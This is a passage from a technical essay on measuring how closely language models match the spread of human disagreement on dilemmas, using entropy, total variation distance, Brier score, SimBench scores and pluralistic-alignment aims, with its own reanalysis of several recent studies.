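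How much a model seems to improve also depends on the measure. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares two ways of training classifiers to identify emotion in recorded speech: on listeners' most popular label, or on their full vote shares. Training on vote shares cut KL divergence by 58%, from 1.223 to 0.510, but cut the Brier score by 31%, from 0.236 to 0.162. The classifiers were about equally good at naming the most popular label. The classifiers' confident mistakes probably dominated the KL figure, so describing the result as "58% closer to people" would be misleading.

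None of these distances uses the order of the options, so they have the same blind spot on rating scales as entropy does.

Averaging across items before comparing loses even more information. Kohli reports a distributional ECE, which groups items by the model's probability for an option and compares each group's average probability with its average human share. The model that gives 0.733 to the first option in every scenario gets a perfect 0 on this measure because its errors cancel within the group.

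### Rank agreement

Baan and colleagues' ranking score (RankCS) is the share of scenarios on which the model puts all the options in the same order as people do:

$$\text{RankCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[\text{order}(q_i) = \text{order}(p_i)\bigr],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the orders match and 0 if not. With two options this is just accuracy against the majority. The 99/1 model scores 1 and the reversing model 0.67, the opposite of their order by entropy. Rank agreement complements entropy well for this reason, but, like a majority label, it ignores the sizes of the shares.

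*Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rankings deserve more weight because they vary less between groups of people. It compares every pair of groups on 15 language inference items that four groups had each labelled. The shares of each label were identical in 2.2% of comparisons, while the rankings matched in 43.3%.

This supports reporting rankings, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. The groups had between four and 100 annotators per item, and four people can't produce a 62/25/13 split however similar their views are. Three options have only six possible orders without ties, so some rankings would match by chance. Even so, the rankings differed in more than half of the comparisons. A fairer test would compare the average TVD between groups with an average rank correlation, because neither requires an exact match.

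Rankings are unreliable when votes are close. If the population splits 55/45 on the diaries, about 13% of samples of 100 people would have the opposite majority, and another 5% would be tied. Baan and colleagues don't specify a rule for ties. In the speech experiments, a fixed rule picked the winner when two emotions tied. On those clips, training on vote shares made the classifier worse at naming the arbitrary winner but brought its predictions much closer to the votes. It is better to exclude ties from the ranking score and report how many there were.

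### Is total variation distance a proper scoring rule?

Baan and colleagues list as an advantage of TVD that, unlike ECE, it is a proper scoring rule, and they cite Gneiting and Raftery (2005). *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* defines a scoring rule as one that scores a forecaster's stated probabilities against the outcome that happens. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probabilities are $p$ can't expect a better score by stating anything other than $p$. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

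For decision scenarios, the outcome is one person's answer. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that the Brier score for one outcome is the squared distance between the forecast and a distribution with all its weight on that outcome. TVD works the same way. If the person picks option $y$, the distance is $1 - q_y$, and over many people it averages

$$\sum_y p_y (1 - q_y) = 1 - \sum_k p_k q_k .$$

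The forecaster minimizes this by putting all the probability on the most popular answer. The table shows the result for the expenses scenario, where 70% of people say nothing.

| Forecast | Average TVD from single votes | Average Brier score | Average log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 70/30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.881 |
| 90/10 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1.103 |
| 100/0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | infinite |

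The expected Brier score and log loss are both lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Expected total variation distance (TVD) keeps falling as the forecast becomes more extreme, so TVD isn't a proper scoring rule.

Theory gives the same result. Any proper rule has an entropy, which is the expected score of the honest forecast, and a divergence, which is how much worse any other forecast is expected to score. For log loss, these are Shannon entropy and KL divergence. For the Brier score, they are the Gini–Simpson index (the 0.42 in the table) and the squared distance between the shares. Gneiting and Raftery cite the statistician Leonard Savage's result that, with two options, a symmetric divergence can come from a proper rule only if it is proportional to the squared difference in shares. TVD is the absolute difference, so it does not meet this condition. They also cite a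 proof that no proper scoring rule ranks forecasts in the same order as this kind of distance.

Baan and colleagues' results still hold, however, because they compare the model with the shares of 100 votes rather than with single votes, and the distance from known shares is 0 only when the model matches them. The problem appears when there are fewer votes. With five respondents per scenario and a true split of 70/30, a forecast of 80/20 has an average TVD of 0.167 from the observed shares, while a forecast of the true split averages 0.173. A researcher who used such data to choose between models would slightly favour the overconfident one.

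TVD can also reward a forecast more extreme than the model's expected split when the human shares are exact but the model is unsure what they are. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to a 90/10 split on an unfamiliar scenario and 40% to a 10/90 split. Its expected split is 58/42. Forecasting 58/42 gives an expected TVD of 0.384, but forecasting 90/10 gives 0.32. Under squared distance, 58/42 is the best forecast. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) illustrates the general point with simulated two-option predictions. Their mean was the fixed forecast with the smallest average distance from them under squared error and KL divergence, but not under absolute error.

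TVD is still the easiest distance to explain, and it is always finite. It works well for describing how far a model is from well-measured shares, but the Brier score is safer for training models, tuning temperatures or scoring scenarios with few votes.

### An even split, a constant spread and a second sample of people

A mean TVD of 0.14 can be judged only against what a trivial method would score and how well people themselves could do.

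Splitting probability evenly over the options requires no knowledge of the scenario. In the running example, the 99/1 model does worse than this even split, with a mean TVD of 0.257 compared with 0.233.

A harder test uses a model that gets every majority answer right but gives all scenarios the same spread, however contested they are. If it puts 0.733 on every majority answer, its mean TVD is 0.144, only slightly worse than the reversing model's 0.133. Kohli ran a version of this test with label smoothing, a training method that replaces each majority label with a mixture of that label and an even split across the options. With three options and a smoothing strength of 0.3, for example, the target on every item is 0.80 for the majority answer and 0.10 for each of the others.

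| Training | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Label smoothing, five strengths | 0.175 to 0.201 | 0.446 to 0.489 |
| Full human shares | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing at the best strength achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence that came from training on 100 human votes per item, without using any of those votes. It produced almost no improvement in entropy correlation. On the third of items with the most disagreement, a strength of 0.5 gave a slightly lower divergence than training on the human votes (0.143 compared with 0.167), but on the third with the least, its divergence was more than twice as high (0.265 compared with 0.121). A model can therefore get a fairly low average divergence by being moderately unsure about every item, and entropy correlation is the measure that detects this.

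A second sample of people marks the other end of the scale. Baan and colleagues scored two human predictors, each based on 20 votes, against all 100 votes. The KL divergence between the two predictors' error distributions was only 0.004, while the divergence between RoBERTa's and a human one was 0.688, or 0.611 after temperature scaling. The classifier's errors were far larger than sampling variation could explain.

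The comparison somewhat overstates how well people match, because the 20 votes are among the 100 they are scored against. Each difference in shares is exactly 80% of what it would be against the other 80 votes. A cleaner design keeps the two groups separate. Kohli did this for models by training on 80 of the annotators and testing on the remaining 20, and the conclusions held.

A model can also score better than a second sample of people. In the running example, two separate groups of 100 people would have a mean TVD of about 0.044 from each other. A model that gave the population's exact shares would have a mean TVD of about 0.031 from either group, since only one side of the comparison would contain sampling error. Scoring better than a second sample therefore doesn't make a model more human than people, because the advantage comes only from avoiding the noise of a small survey.

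### The SimBench score

Hu and colleagues build the even split into their score. With $U$ as the even split, they start from the fraction of the distance between $U$ and the human shares that remains after the model's prediction:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(p,q)}{\text{TVD}(p,U)}\right).$$

As explained earlier, an exact match scores 100, an even split scores 0, and anything further from people than that scores below 0.

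The trouble is the denominator. When people split evenly it is zero, and when they split almost evenly it is tiny. On the diaries it is 0.05, so the 99/1 model, with a TVD of 0.44, would score −780. Its scores on the wallet and the expenses would be 91 and −45, and the average of −245 would reflect little except the diaries. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by $\bar d$, the average of $\text{TVD}(p,U)$ over all the questions in the same dataset:

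$$S_i = 100 - 100 \times \frac{\text{TVD}(p_i,q_i)}{\bar d} .$$

If the three running scenarios are the dataset, the denominator is 0.233 for each of them:

| Scenario | 99/1 model | Reversing model | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | 83 | 100 | −93 |
| Expenses | −24 | −71 | 14 |
| Diaries | −89 | 100 | 79 |
| Average | −10 | 43 | 0 |

Within one dataset, the average score is now a rescaled mean TVD, so it ranks models in the same order. But a score of 0 on a single question no longer means "as good as an even split". An even split scores 79 on the diaries and −93 on the wallet, so a graph of scores against human entropy would rise even for a model that always predicted an even split. Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same question avoids this problem because the reference point cancels.

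The same error can score very differently in different datasets. A TVD of 0.10 scores 75 if the dataset's average distance from an even split is 0.40, and 0 if it is 0.10. Adding consensus questions to a dataset raises this average, which raises the scores of imperfect predictions on all its other questions. The final figure averages over questions, with at most 500 from each dataset, so a dataset that contributes 15 questions has 3% of the weight of one that contributes 500.

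Forecasters have long used scores of this form, called skill scores. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. For SimBench this matters less than the choice of TVD, because the model can't affect the denominator and the human samples are mostly large.

### Figures to report

The table gives a workable set of figures for the two invented models and two of the reference points. "Constant spread" is the model that assigns 0.733 to every majority answer.

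| Figure | 99/1 model | Reversing model | Constant spread | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy gap | −0.639 | 0 | +0.116 | +0.280 |
| Mean absolute entropy gap | 0.639 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.280 |
| Entropy correlation | undefined | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| Mean TVD | 0.257 | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.233 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.186 | 0.107 | 0.054 | 0.163 |
| Majority answers matched | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | ties |

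The reversing model would rank first on the three entropy figures. On the Brier score, it would rank behind a model that can't distinguish the wallet scenario from the diaries scenario. Only the last row shows directly that the reversing model got a majority wrong. KL divergence is a reasonable addition when no probability is zero, and RankCS is a reasonable addition when scenarios have more than two options.

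A benchmark should also report the scores of a second group of respondents, the number of people per scenario, and uncertainty intervals computed by resampling both scenarios and people. Publishing $p$ and $q$ takes one line per scenario and lets anyone compute a different score later. The model's own choices and its forecasts of people's choices should be reported in separate tables.

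## What the measurements show about language models

Most studies find that when language models make their own choices, they favor one option more heavily than people do, especially on scenarios that divide people. When models forecast how a group will answer, the better ones come closer to the human shares than an even split would, but they are still far off. Most of the evidence comes from five studies, but they measured different things, and some of the models they tested are now old.

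| Study | What the models gave | Newest models | Source of the model's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | forecasts of people | GPT-4.1, o4-mini (April 2025) | stated percentages, or token probabilities for base models |
| Russo and colleagues | own verdicts | o1, o3-mini | repeated sampling |
| Sauter and Schirmer | own choices | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | six prompts, ten samples each |
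| Mitic and colleagues | own choices | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 models, 21 wordings |
| Xu and colleagues | own choices | GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 personalities described in prompts |

### Forecasts of how groups answer

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested on SimBench, with 40.80 out of 100. Its mean TVD from the human shares was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for an even split over the options. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which means their predictions were less accurate than an even split.

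Larger models scored higher. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but only at 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Current models may therefore do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although eight models is a small sample. A higher total score could also come entirely from questions on which people agree.

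The five best models did well on survey questions about opinions and worse when people had to choose an action, as in Moral Machine or the gambles in Choices13k. On questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and the funniness of jokes, their forecasts were often less accurate than an even split across the answers. Part of the error on the gambles is noise in the human data, because each question has only about 17 answers. If the population splits 70/30, a model that forecasts exactly 70/30 will still have an average TVD of about 0.09 from the answers of 17 people.

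Forecasts also got worse when the prompt described a specific group, such as people of one age or religion. The five best models lost 1.3 to 4.6 points on average, and nearly 10 when the prompt described how religious the group was. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the loss on typical questions is probably smaller.

### Instruction tuning and contested questions

The most relevant SimBench result comes from 13 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers and measured how much tuning changed the score. Tuning added up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank almost linearly as human entropy rose (r = −0.942), reached zero near 0.8, and was negative above that. With two options, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76/24, so tuning should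 raise the score on the wallet scenario and lower it on the expenses and diaries scenarios.

The line describes averages over many questions, and individual questions follow it much less closely. A regression on all 207,837 question-model pairs, with terms for dataset, model and human entropy, explains 17% of the variation in TVD.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each kind of training rewards. Log loss punishes a base model severely for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so the model learns to cover every common answer. Reinforcement learning rewards it for concentrating on answers that score highly. If developers also penalise the model for moving away from its base version, the ideal result is

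$$q_k \propto p_k \, e^{r_k/\beta} ,$$

where $p_k$ is the base model's probability for option $k$, $r_k$ is the option's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model splits 70/30 on the expenses, "say nothing" earns one point more than "report it", and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of saying nothing then rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, which turns 70/30 into roughly 95/5 and lowers the entropy from 0.881 to 0.31. The same one-point advantage for burning the diaries turns 55/45 into 90/10. A modest preference among raters can therefore remove most of a real disagreement.

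This mechanism is plausible, but the straight line is weak evidence that base models represent human disagreement better. The line would also appear if tuning replaced an even split with a confident guess. In the table, an even split stands in for the base model, and a model certain of every majority answer stands in for the tuned one.

| Scenario | Human entropy | TVD, even split | TVD, certain of the majority | Gain from certainty |
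|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | 0.286 | 0.45 | 0.05 | +0.40 |
| Expenses | 0.881 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Diaries | 0.993 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.40 |

Neither predictor distinguishes contested scenarios from uncontested ones, yet the gain has a correlation of −0.97 with human entropy. The crossover is also in the right place. With two options, an even split beats certainty when the majority is smaller than 75%, which means an entropy above 0.811. With three to five options, the crossover lies between 0.76 and 0.79 if the minority answers are spread evenly.

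The regression supports this reading. With two options, the TVD of a flat guess falls by 0.5 from a unanimous scenario to an even split, while the TVD of a model certain of the majority answer rises by 0.5. A model equally close to people's answers in every scenario would have a slope of zero. The base models had a slope of −0.245, about halfway between zero and the slope of a flat guess, and the tuned models had a slope of +0.100. By this measure, the accuracy of tuned models depends less on how divided people are.

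Some base models predict human answers clearly better than an even split does. On the questions about whole populations, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had a mean TVD of 0.271, compared with 0.335 for an even split. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was only slightly better than the even split, at 0.331. Testing whether the base models distinguish contested questions from others would require each model's entropy correlation, or its advantage over an even split at each level of human entropy.

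The crossover also varies by model. For nine of the pairs, the regression coefficients imply values from 0.67 for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to 0.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so 0.8 is not a fixed threshold above which base models are the better choice.

### The effect of the elicitation method

Another problem with the comparison is that Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for the base models but stated percentages for the tuned ones. Tuning looks harmful if both versions answer through token probabilities, but helpful on average if each uses its better method.

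This affects how to read the mediation analysis, which splits the effect of tuning on the score into two parts. One regression estimates how much tuning changes the entropy of a model's predictions, and another estimates how the score depends on both tuning and that entropy. Tuning lowered normalised entropy by 0.11, and each full unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.60 points higher. Multiplying the unrounded values gives a loss of 1.74 points through lower entropy. The remaining effect of tuning was +6.46 points, for a total of +4.72.

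Hu and colleagues suggest that the +6.46 reflects better instruction following. But every tuned model also switched to stated percentages, so this figure combines the effects of training and of the change in method. The calculation of the −1.74 treats extra entropy as having the same effect on every question, when it should help on the diaries and hurt on the wallet. The figure is an average for SimBench's particular mix of questions, and its sign could reverse on a benchmark with more consensus questions.

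SimBench allows a cleaner comparison for OLMo 2 because it includes versions of the model from several stages of training after the base model. In the first stage, the model is trained to imitate example responses. In the next, it is trained on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Models from both stages gave their answers as percentages.

| OLMo 2 size | After imitation | After preference training | Final version |
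|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32 billion | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

Preference training raised the score at the two larger sizes and lowered it at the smallest. So it doesn't always damage forecasts, though it can badly damage accuracy calibration, as described earlier. These overall scores don't show whether the larger models improved on contested questions or only became better at producing sensible percentages.

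### Verdicts on Reddit dilemmas

The evidence that models are too certain is stronger for their own choices. Russo and colleagues asked ten models to judge each of their 1,618 dilemmas as many times as people had judged it, at temperature 1. Because each dilemma had two possible verdicts, the total variation distance (TVD) is the absolute difference between the share of the model's answers that gave one verdict and the share of human answers that gave the same verdict.

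The GPT models had the smallest average difference, 0.25, followed by the Claude models with 0.28. These models date from about 2024 and early 2025. They came close to people when at least 90% of readers agreed. On the dilemmas nearest an even split, the difference for the GPT models rose to 0.34, and the models often gave the same verdict almost every time.

Chance explains only part of that 0.34. If a model had exactly the right probabilities on an evenly split dilemma, 32 samples from it would differ from 32 human verdicts by about 0.10 on average.

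The best single models' overall average difference of 0.25 is no better than a model would get by always answering 50/50, assuming the size of the majority is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, as it roughly was in the preprint. Under the same assumption, a model that was always certain of the majority verdict would also average 0.25. The best single models did better than the 50/50 model on the clear cases and worse on the close ones.

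The models also drew on a narrower range of values to explain their verdicts. Russo and colleagues extracted the values that people and models mentioned in their explanations and sorted them into 60 categories, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. The average normalised entropy of the values was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people, and the difference was greatest on the close dilemmas.

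This measures variety in explanations, which can differ from variety in verdicts, since 32 people can all condemn someone for different reasons. Some of the difference could also come from writing style, because one model will describe the same consideration in similar words each time. But the finding makes it less likely that the models weigh the same range of considerations as people and differ only in settling on one verdict.

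### From uncertain in 2023 to decided in 2025

Scherrer and colleagues surveyed language models with MoralChoice in 2023. Most models chose the obviously better action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in many of the high-ambiguity ones, which is broadly how a human-calibrated model should behave.

Later models favor one action much more strongly. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios in November 2025. In 19 of the models, the median probability of the rule-breaking action was below one half, and most companies' newer models avoided rule-breaking more strongly than their older ones. On the 108 scenarios that had every variation, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were within 10 percentage points of an even split about 6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for models trained on less than 5 trillion tokens.

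In the survey of 132 people, answers were split between 30/70 and 70/30 on 12 of the 20 scenarios (60%). Answers from the GPT models and the two Claude 4.5 models were in that range on at most four of the same scenarios (20%). Only about 33 people answered each version, so a few of the human results could be on the wrong side of the limits by chance, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of eight scenarios.

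The strongest models were also not the closest to people. DeepSeek-V3 came closest, differing from the human share by 0.240 on average, while GPT-5.1 differed by 0.412. A model that always answered 50/50 would have differed by at most 0.32, since people were within 0.20 of an even split on 12 scenarios and could be at most 0.50 away on the other eight. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were all above that limit.

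Sauter and Schirmer tested whether models matched people's leaning on each scenario, using three classes: mostly breaking the rule, mostly keeping it, and ambiguous. GPT-4o Mini did best, matching on 65% of the scenarios. Two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, matched on only 30% and 35%, even though they were near an even split about as often as people were. Much of the older models' uncertainty may therefore have been noise, and its decline in newer models does not necessarily mean that models have become worse at recognising hard choices.

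Some of Llama-2-7B-Chat's apparent indecision may also come from the scoring, which counted its many unusable question forms as 50/50. Claude 3 Haiku is a more convincing example of a hesitant model. It was near an even split on half of the 20 scenarios, matched people's leaning on 45%, and differed from the human share by 0.261 on average.

A model that matches people on one version of a scenario may also fail to match them on another. When Sauter and Schirmer added details to the scenarios, nearly all models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the models responded most to a statement of the good consequences, while the people surveyed responded most when the victims were their own family. GPT-5.1's shifts across scenarios were hardly related to the human shifts, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.11 for the three kinds of detail.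 These estimates are imprecise, since a rank correlation across 20 scenarios has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, but they provide no evidence that GPT-5.1 responds to changes in wording as people do.

### Results from 2026

Mitic and colleagues gave their ten dilemmas about AI assistants to 23 models from six companies, in 21 wordings and with the options in both orders. The table shows how often people and models chose the answer that most people preferred. It leaves out people and models that switched answers when the order changed.

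| Scenario | People | All 23 models | Newest model from each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial achievement gaps | 56.5% | 14.7% | 27.1% |
| Disaster relief drone | 54.8% | 14.2% | 19.4% |
| Stopping antidepressants | 57.3% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| Drug company claim | 53.2% | 48.3% | 28.6% |
| Satire | 74.4% | 30.2% | 21.6% |
| Building contractor | 52.2% | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Loan approvals | 57.5% | 38.6% | 51.0% |
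| Giving up chemotherapy | 61.8% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Weak novel | 71.6% | 87.1% | 79.8% |
| Resignation letter | 64.1% | 98.4% | 100.0% |

Four scenarios fit Mitic and colleagues' summary that human majorities run from 52% to 74%, while models that agree with them do so 87–99% of the time. On the contractor scenario, the models agree with people only 65% of the time. On the other five, most of the models' answers go against the human majority, though only narrowly on the drug company claim. (The paper's text counts three such scenarios, but its table shows five.) The models are therefore too certain on some scenarios and favour the wrong side on others. The average TVD between the models and people is 0.28, compared with 0.10 between an even split and people.

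The figures combine answers from many models, mostly run at temperature 0. A combined share near one half, as on the drug company claim, could come from models that each answer consistently but differ from one another. A single model's answers therefore probably vary less than the table suggests. On the resignation letter, even a user who could pick from all 23 models would rarely get the answer that 36% of people prefer.

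Random answering does not explain this, because in all six companies' model families the newest version was less affected by option order than the oldest, and average consistency rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

Models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also varied less than people in their choices in the companion-robot scenarios of Xu and colleagues. People's choices had an average entropy of 1.77 bits per scenario, while the seven models' averages ranged from 0.62 to 1.33 bits. In samples of equal size, people chose an average of 4.68 different actions per scenario, and the models averaged between 2.06 and 3.46.

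These models were good at finding popular actions. Xu and colleagues found that the action GPT-5.6 Sol chose most often in each scenario matched 41.0% of people's first choices. Always naming the most popular human choice would have matched 49.1%. Across all scenarios combined, the models' mix of behaviour was also fairly close to people's. With the actions sorted into seven categories, such as seeking contact or staying quietly nearby, the TVD from people's mix was 0.086 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.172 for the furthest model, Qwen3.8-Max. These totals don't show how little the models varied within each scenario.

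The low entropy is striking because each model was given 16 different personalities, which were supposed to produce variety. But this design doesn't show how often a model would change its answer to one fixed prompt. Xu and colleagues note that separating this variation from the variation between personalities would require repeated sampling.

Much of the variation in human answers may come from people who would change their own answers. Each participant saw one scenario twice, and 56 of the 99 with usable answers (57%) picked a different first choice the second time. On average, 51.5% of people chose a scenario's most popular action, and at that level two different people would disagree between 50% and 73% of the time. People may therefore have differed from themselves almost as much as from one another. One repeat per person is too little to settle this, but part of the variation that the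 models fail to reproduce is probably indecision or inattention.

### Reasoning before answering

Longer reasoning has improved models a great deal in mathematics and programming, but it made little difference to SimBench scores.

| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.89 | 33.16 |

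Hu and colleagues varied the amount of built-in reasoning for o4-mini and Claude, and asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step about how members of the group would reason. The results changed by less than 1.5 points in every case. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that deliberation makes the imagined people too rational, since real respondents often use quick rules of thumb.

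An average over all questions could also hide a loss on contested questions behind a gain on easy ones. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* found some evidence that models trained for long reasoning do worse on the most divisive items. One possible reason is that this training rewards reaching a single correct answer, and a long argument for one option can lower the probability the model gives to the other.

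There is little evidence on how reasoning affects the entropy of a model's own choices. Sauter and Schirmer found that turning on reasoning in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B changed the average share of rule-breaking choices by at most 2.5 percentage points, with one exception of 5.4 points for Qwen3-8B. But the average can stay the same while entropy changes. If a model broke the rule half the time in every scenario, and reasoning made it always break the rule in half of the scenarios and never in the others, the average share would still be one half, but the entropy in each scenario would fall from 1 bit to 0. Testing the effect on entropy would therefore require comparing the entropy of each scenario with and without reasoning.

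### Attempts to close the gap

Several methods bring a model's answers closer to people's. It matters whether they teach the model which scenarios people disagree about or only make it less certain about everything, as a higher temperature does.

On the Reddit dilemmas, the second kind of improvement would be large. If majorities are again spread evenly between 50% and 100%, a model that gives every majority verdict a probability of 0.75 has an average TVD of 0.125. This is half the difference that Russo and colleagues measured for the GPT models, so a method could halve the error on such a set without identifying which dilemmas are close.

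Describing a different person in each prompt is one way to add variety. Russo and colleagues drew ages and genders from the people who comment on the forum, and in another version added estimates of their political leaning. These prompts did about as well as the Claude models and worse than the GPT models with no description. In the robot study, models given 16 personalities also varied much less in their answers than people did. Age and gender explain little of most disagreements, so even a model that played every role perfectly would need another source of variety.

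Combining models worked slightly better. When Russo and colleagues collected each set of verdicts from a group of different models, the average difference from people fell from 0.25 for the best single models to 0.22. On the closest dilemmas, it fell from 0.34 to 0.30. Combining models can improve the match on each scenario only if the models disagree with one another on the scenarios that divide people. The results from the ten dilemmas of Mitic and colleagues are mixed. Their 23 models split almost evenly on the drug company claim, as people did, but were almost unanimous on the chemotherapy scenario, where people split 62/38.

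Russo and colleagues also developed a prompting method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, that uses the values people mention in their explanations. For each topic, such as family or work, it estimates how often people appeal to each of the 60 values. It then samples a set of values from these frequencies and prompts the model to reason with them. They report that the method improved alignment with people by 64.3% and increased the diversity of values by 13.1%.

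The improvement is larger than that of any other prompting method tested, but the method has no direct information about how contested a dilemma is. It draws values from the same frequencies for an obvious case and a close one on the same topic. The entropy of the values also rose at every level of human agreement, including where nearly everyone gave the same verdict. That would be harmless if the model reached the right verdict for more varied reasons, but it could also reflect a general loss of certainty. Ruling that out would require comparing the entropy of the model's verdicts with that of people's verdicts on each dilemma.

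Further training on human choices raised the scores of two Llama 3.1 models. Other researchers made Centaur and Minitaur by training the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models further on Psych-101, a large collection of laboratory experiments. The score rose from 1.21 to 8.54 for Centaur and from 4.12 to 14.50 for Minitaur. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from these models and the originals, so the elicitation method can't explain the increases.

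Both trained models were weakest on consensus questions and improved as human entropy rose, while the instruction-tuned versions showed the opposite pattern. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on behaviour preserves a model's ability to represent diverse answers. But an even split also scores higher as human entropy rises, because it is closer to divided answers. The trained models' higher total scores show that they learned something about people, but not that they can tell a contested question from a settled one. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 16.56 overall, higher than Centaur, even though it stated percentages.

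Kohli's experiment on ChaosNLI, described earlier, is the clearest evidence that training can teach this distinction. Training on the full distribution of human votes raised the entropy correlation from 0.487 to 0.643, while label smoothing never got it above 0.489, so the improvement must have come from the information in the votes.

Kohli's model was a small text classifier, and all its items came from the same kind of task. It is unclear whether a large language model that learned the answer shares for dilemmas about expenses and inheritance could also identify a contested medical decision. To find out, researchers could train a model on some topics and measure entropy correlation on others, with a constant-spread model as the baseline. The test would need both scenarios on which people agree and contested ones, with at least several dozen answers to each.

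## Whether a model should reproduce human disagreement

Whether a close match with human answers is a good result depends on whether the model is forecasting how people will answer, advising one person, or acting itself. For the diaries scenario, 55/45 is exactly right as a forecast. It is much less clear that a model should advise 45 of every 100 users to hand the diaries over, or that a model in charge of the diaries should choose at random with those odds.

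### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims for a model that serves people with different values. Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means adopting a particular perspective on request. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a stated population does.

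| Aim | A good result on the diaries | Entropy of the model's picks |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | explains the reasons for burning them and for handing them over | none, since the model need not pick |
| Steerable | says "burn them" when asked to put the wishes of the dead first | 0 |
| Distributional | picks "burn them" in 55% of runs | 0.993 |

Only the distributional aim makes human entropy a direct target, because a model that matches the human distribution must also match its entropy. An Overton answer could stay the same if the split were 80/20, as long as both views remained reasonable. The right entropy for a steered answer depends on the requested view, not on how divided the public is. The steered and distributional aims overlap when the requested perspective belongs to a group, since its members also disagree with one another. Russo and colleagues tested the distributional aim by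 comparing repeated model verdicts with the share of Reddit readers who gave each verdict.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey 70 works in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, using the same three aims and a separate question about whose answers define success. Twenty-nine papers were specific enough on both points to classify. Some pursued several aims or used several reference groups, which gave 38 entries: 4 for Overton pluralism, 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional. All four entries for Overton pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues think suits advice, used a whole population as the reference, so none tested which views people consider reasonable within a particular country or subgroup. These counts cover only the papers that met the survey's criteria.

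Overton pluralism needs its own measures. Wu and Bodhwani suggest two, based on the set of views that people support, $O_H$, and the set that the model presents, $O_M$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|} .$$

If people support four responses to the expenses scenario and a model lists three of them plus one nobody supports, both measures are 3/4. Neither measure depends on how many people hold each view.

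### Forecasting how people will answer

A researcher who uses a model to pilot a survey needs it to reproduce the share of people who give each answer, including answers that rest on factual mistakes or that the researcher finds repugnant. Matching human entropy is therefore part of the model's task. The model should allow for careless clicks if it is forecasting survey results, but not if it is forecasting people's considered views.

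The model that best predicts people's choices may not be the one that gives the best advice. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers, using 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games such as bargaining. The base model's probabilities correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In simpler settings, tuned models did better, in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries.

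Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning moves predictions towards behaviour that people approve of. This helps when people act roughly as theory recommends, but not when they bluff or retaliate. The researchers read token probabilities from both tuned and untuned models, so their comparison avoids SimBench's change of method. Correlation doesn't measure whether the probabilities had the right spread, but the results are a reason to choose a forecasting model separately from the model that users talk to.

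### What matching could do for people who ask for advice

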